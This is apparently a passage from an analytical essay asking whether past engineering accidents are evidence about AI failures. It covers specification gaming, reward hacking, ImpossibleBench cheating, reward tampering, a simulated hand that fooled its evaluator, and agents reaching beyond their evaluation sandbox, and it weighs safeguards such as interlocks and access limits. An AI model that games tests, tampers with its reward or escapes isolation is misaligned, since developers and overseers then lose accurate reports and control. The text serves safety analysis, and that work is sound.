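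The argument needs only a weaker premise, that AI developers, like other people, can leave details out because they overlook them, think them unlikely or decide that dealing with them would cost too much. This premise supports only part of the conclusion. Old accidents are evidence that skilled people leave gaps in specifications and that testing misses some of them, but they do not show how often an AI system will exploit one.

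### Rules that do not search

A fixed rule does not search for loopholes. Krentsel and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a race condition, the type of fault behind the Tyler accidents. A race condition that simply escapes the tests is a latent fault. But an AI agent might remove the locks that keep a program's tasks from interfering with each other, because the program runs faster without them. If the tests leave out the workload that would expose the resulting race, Krentsel and colleagues call it reward hacking. The code could be identical in both cases, but in the second the agent kept the fault because it improved the score.

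One reply is that people often search for loopholes in fixed rules. In the flash crash, market makers met their duty to quote prices by offering to buy shares for a penny. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, counts similar behaviour in economics, education and healthcare as evidence that specification gaming is widespread. These cases are better analogies for AI than the Warsaw accident, because traders and teachers adapt to the rules. Most of Hadshar's clear AI examples came from toy environments, and none had been catastrophic by 2023.

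The hospital software falls somewhere in between, because its training favoured whatever predicted costs but the software did not try out exploits. Hadshar classes it as specification gaming in a deployed system.

Search can also happen at different times. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, which a model learns during training, from gaming during deployment, in which it exploits a flaw in the task at hand. An A320's braking logic could do neither. In a model, gaming during deployment often results from reward hacking, but it can happen on a task that the developers never used in training.

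### Bugs in the program and bugs around it

Knight Capital's losses came mainly from a copying mistake, and the Tyler accidents required a coding error, so neither case is good evidence that a gap in a specification is enough to cause harm. Such cases should be left out of the argument. The accidents at Warsaw and Tempe, the 737 MAX crashes and the hospital software still support that claim.

However, a search can select for behavior that exploits coding errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment has bugs or lacks constraints, and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together specify the task. The Riverraid agents that held their plane still were exploiting a bug in the simulator. The bug was an implementation error by the simulator's programmers, but it also meant that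 the researchers who designed the task had made a false domain assumption. Knight's bug was different because no search had selected the router for its ability to exploit it.

Definitions of reward hacking still vary at this boundary. Krentsel and colleagues exclude cases in which the tests accept a program that violates the written requirements, even under the conditions the developers assumed. They call this an evaluation gap. Applied literally, their definition would exclude much of the cheating in ImpossibleBench, where a model could pass a test only by disobeying the written instructions, although most people would see that as a central example of reward hacking.

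### The people around the system

Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that the usual focus on a developer's control over the reward and training leaves out the main causes of real failures. They compared real cases with problems from the 2016 paper that described the robot and the vase.

Before Uber's crash in Tempe, the company's managers could review how operators had behaved on past drives, but they rarely did. In a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and it neither braked nor gave a warning. The driver could have overridden Autopilot, but investigators found that he relied on it too much.

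The third case was a version of IBM's Watson for recommending cancer treatments, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. The system drew on medical guidelines and journal articles because privacy laws prevented it from using patient records. After regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer. Four patients were too few for Watson to change its recommendations. The project ended before any doctor was confident enough to use the system on real patients.

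Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute such failures to a technical malfunction, and more often find that a system interacted badly with its users and other people. Three hand-picked cases cannot show how often this is true. They also overstate one finding by reporting Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* attributes three contributing factors to that culture but does not name it as the probable cause.

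All three cases also contain a specification failure. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking to soften a crash and relied on the operator to act instead, which the lack of supervision made less likely. Tesla's car used the driver's handling of the steering wheel as a proxy for attention. Watson used published guidelines as a proxy for experience with patients. The organisational and specification explanations are compatible, because an organisation writes the specification and decides which assumptions to check and which warnings to act on.

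The objection does refute the claim that a better objective would have been enough, because no change to the car's objective would have made Uber's managers review the recordings. But an objective can affect behaviour even when no organisation is involved. The simulated traffic had no managers or users, and changing only the reward changed what the cars did.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further, arguing that safety is a property of a whole system, including its users and institutions, so testing an AI model alone cannot establish it. Kroll and colleagues agree. Yet these critics also use old accidents as evidence about AI. Kroll and colleagues draw lessons from the Therac-25, the 737 MAX and the Tempe crash, and Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven lessons that Leveson drew from earlier automation. They accept the conclusion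 of the continuity argument for a different reason, because they think organisations behave in similar ways in the old and new cases.

### Objective, learning or execution

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against blaming the objective before tracing the cause of the failure. A system does not necessarily maximise the reward its developers used in training. Bad behaviour can start with the specification, what the system learned, how it carried out the task, or some combination.

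A system trained on a sound objective can still acquire a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it in new situations. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Hadshar found few examples of it, and those were open to interpretation. Errors of execution are more familiar. For example, Krentsel and colleagues describe coding agents that call nonexistent software packages, although nothing rewarded them for it. Sometimes the cause is a matter of judgement, as one researcher whom Hadshar interviewed said of language models' false statements, which might be specification gaming or simply a lack of ability.

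This warning does not refute the continuity argument, because investigators of older systems also have to distinguish a bad specification from a program that departs from it. Training makes the distinction harder to draw because the developers did not write the resulting rule and cannot read it line by line. The best check is to change only the objective, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital software.

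Sienicki and Sienicki also show when a slightly wrong objective does little harm. Suppose the stated score never differs from the true value of any available policy by more than 3 points. The best policy may score 3 points too low, and the one the system chooses may score 3 points too high, so the chosen policy can be at most 6 points worse than the best. In general, an error of at most ε leads to a loss of at most 2ε.

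The limit has to hold for every policy the system could choose, including untested ones. In the traffic simulation, the error became enormous only when a car stopped permanently on the ramp.

### One harmful sequence in a million

These objections leave room for an intermediate view, in which the defect is the same but the way it comes to light differs. Suppose a system makes six choices in a row, each from ten options, so that there are a million possible sequences. One of them does harm and also scores well. If each run picks a sequence at random, the probability of meeting the harmful one at least once in n independent runs is

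1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

| Runs | Probability of meeting the harmful sequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A directed search may need far fewer runs. Suppose the score rises by one point for each choice that matches the harmful sequence. The search can then start from any sequence, change one choice at a time and keep whichever option scores best. It needs one run to start and at most nine more for each of the six choices, so it reaches the harmful sequence within 55 runs.

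The advantage depends on the score rising step by step. If it rose only when all six choices matched, a near miss would score the same as any other miss, and even a search that never repeated itself would need about half a million runs on average. In CoastRunners, the agent earned points for each target it hit, which made circling in the lagoon easy to learn. Coding agents also get detailed feedback, because each failed test or benchmark score shows them more about what the tests reward.

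A capable optimiser is dangerous only if the harmful sequence also scores well. If it scored badly, a directed search would move away from it, and the system would be safer than one that acted at random.

Repeated use can expose a fixed rule to rare cases without any search. An aircraft's software handles a great many landings, so a case that is rare in any one landing can become likely to occur at least once. But real situations are not independent random draws. A storm, for example, can affect every landing at an airport.

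On this view, the accident record is good evidence that competent engineers build systems with such defects, but not of how long the defects will stay hidden. That depends on the number of tries and whether anything directs those tries toward the defects.

### Safeguards that carry over

An independent interlock works whatever the reason for the dangerous command. The Therac-20's circuits kept the beam off without any information about why the computer had issued the command, and they would have done the same if a learning system had issued it to raise a score. The evidence from older machines is strong but narrow, because it rests largely on one comparison between two machine models. The evidence from AI supports the same conclusion. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench almost eliminated cheating, and in most of the agent incidents that Bouke reviewed, the environment had allowed the harmful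 action to succeed.

The system must not be able to alter its own interlock. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers usually assume a system cannot affect its own specification. That is true of a thermostat, which cannot turn its own dial, but an AI agent might be able to alter the file that stores its reward, an act they call reward tampering. An interlock is likewise not independent if the agent can edit its code. An interlock can also rely on a bad proxy, as at Warsaw, and an optimiser might learn to satisfy that proxy without meeting the safe condition.

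Limits on authority carry over for much the same reason. Krentsel and colleagues recommend giving agents only the access a task needs and blocking network connections unless somebody has allowed them. These limits remove harmful sequences from those a search can reach, including ones nobody has thought of. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached outside companies' systems because the agents were less isolated than the evaluators had assumed. The incident shows what can happen when a limit fails, but not how well limits work when engineers have checked them.

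Krentsel and colleagues also recommend introducing software in stages, running it first on recorded data, then alongside the old system without affecting users, and then for a small group of users. This limits the damage from a fixed rule or an optimiser only if the harm shows up quickly, and the harm from the hospital software did not.

Hazard analysis is useful because it starts from the harm and works back to the constraints that would prevent it, so the analyst doesn't have to predict every way a system could cause that harm. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) adapts Leveson's method to systems that use machine learning, but notes that it takes a lot of work and needs experts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The paper derives safety constraints from hazards such as a tampered system description that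 steers the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

These papers show that the method produces sensible constraints for AI systems, but not that the constraints reduce accidents. The method may also be harder to apply to AI agents, because an analyst can list every command a braking controller can give but not every program a coding agent might write.

### Safeguards that weaken

Testing a fixed rule on typical use can give a useful bound on how often it causes harm. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of harm per run, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million independent runs without harm. Three million harmless runs are therefore good evidence that the rate is below one in a million, as long as future runs resemble the tested ones.

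Further training or a stronger algorithm breaks that condition, because the system shifts towards whatever scores well. The evidence for this is fairly good, at least in simulations such as Pan and colleagues', where the behaviour of small networks was a poor guide to that of larger ones.

Testers can respond by searching too. Critical events on real roads are rare and expensive to collect, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites work that used learning-based search to expose failures in automated driving. Krentsel and colleagues recommend having reviewers look for programs that meet the requirements but defeat their purpose, and running final tests on data that the developers' agents have never used. They warn that adding reviewers helps little if all the reviewers work from the same incomplete documents. A search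 that finds no failures is weak evidence that a stronger search would find none.

Patching loopholes one at a time is a poor method for fixed systems, as the Therac-25 showed, and it may work even less well for optimisers. A patch to a fixed rule usually removes some of the risk. If ten faults are equally likely to cause harm, repairing one reduces the rate of harm by about a tenth. But if an optimiser has found the best-scoring of ten loopholes and that one is patched, it may move to the next best, so the harm may not fall at all.

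There is less evidence for this last claim. In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only left the models with other ways to cheat. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated hand trained to grasp an object using human feedback, which should have avoided the gaps in a hand-written reward. Instead, the hand hovered between the camera and the object, so it looked to the evaluator as if it were grasping the object.

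Patches sometimes work, however. Telling models not to record invalid sales brought gaming in that task close to zero. In principle, designers don't have to close every loophole, as long as doing the task properly scores better than exploiting any that remain.
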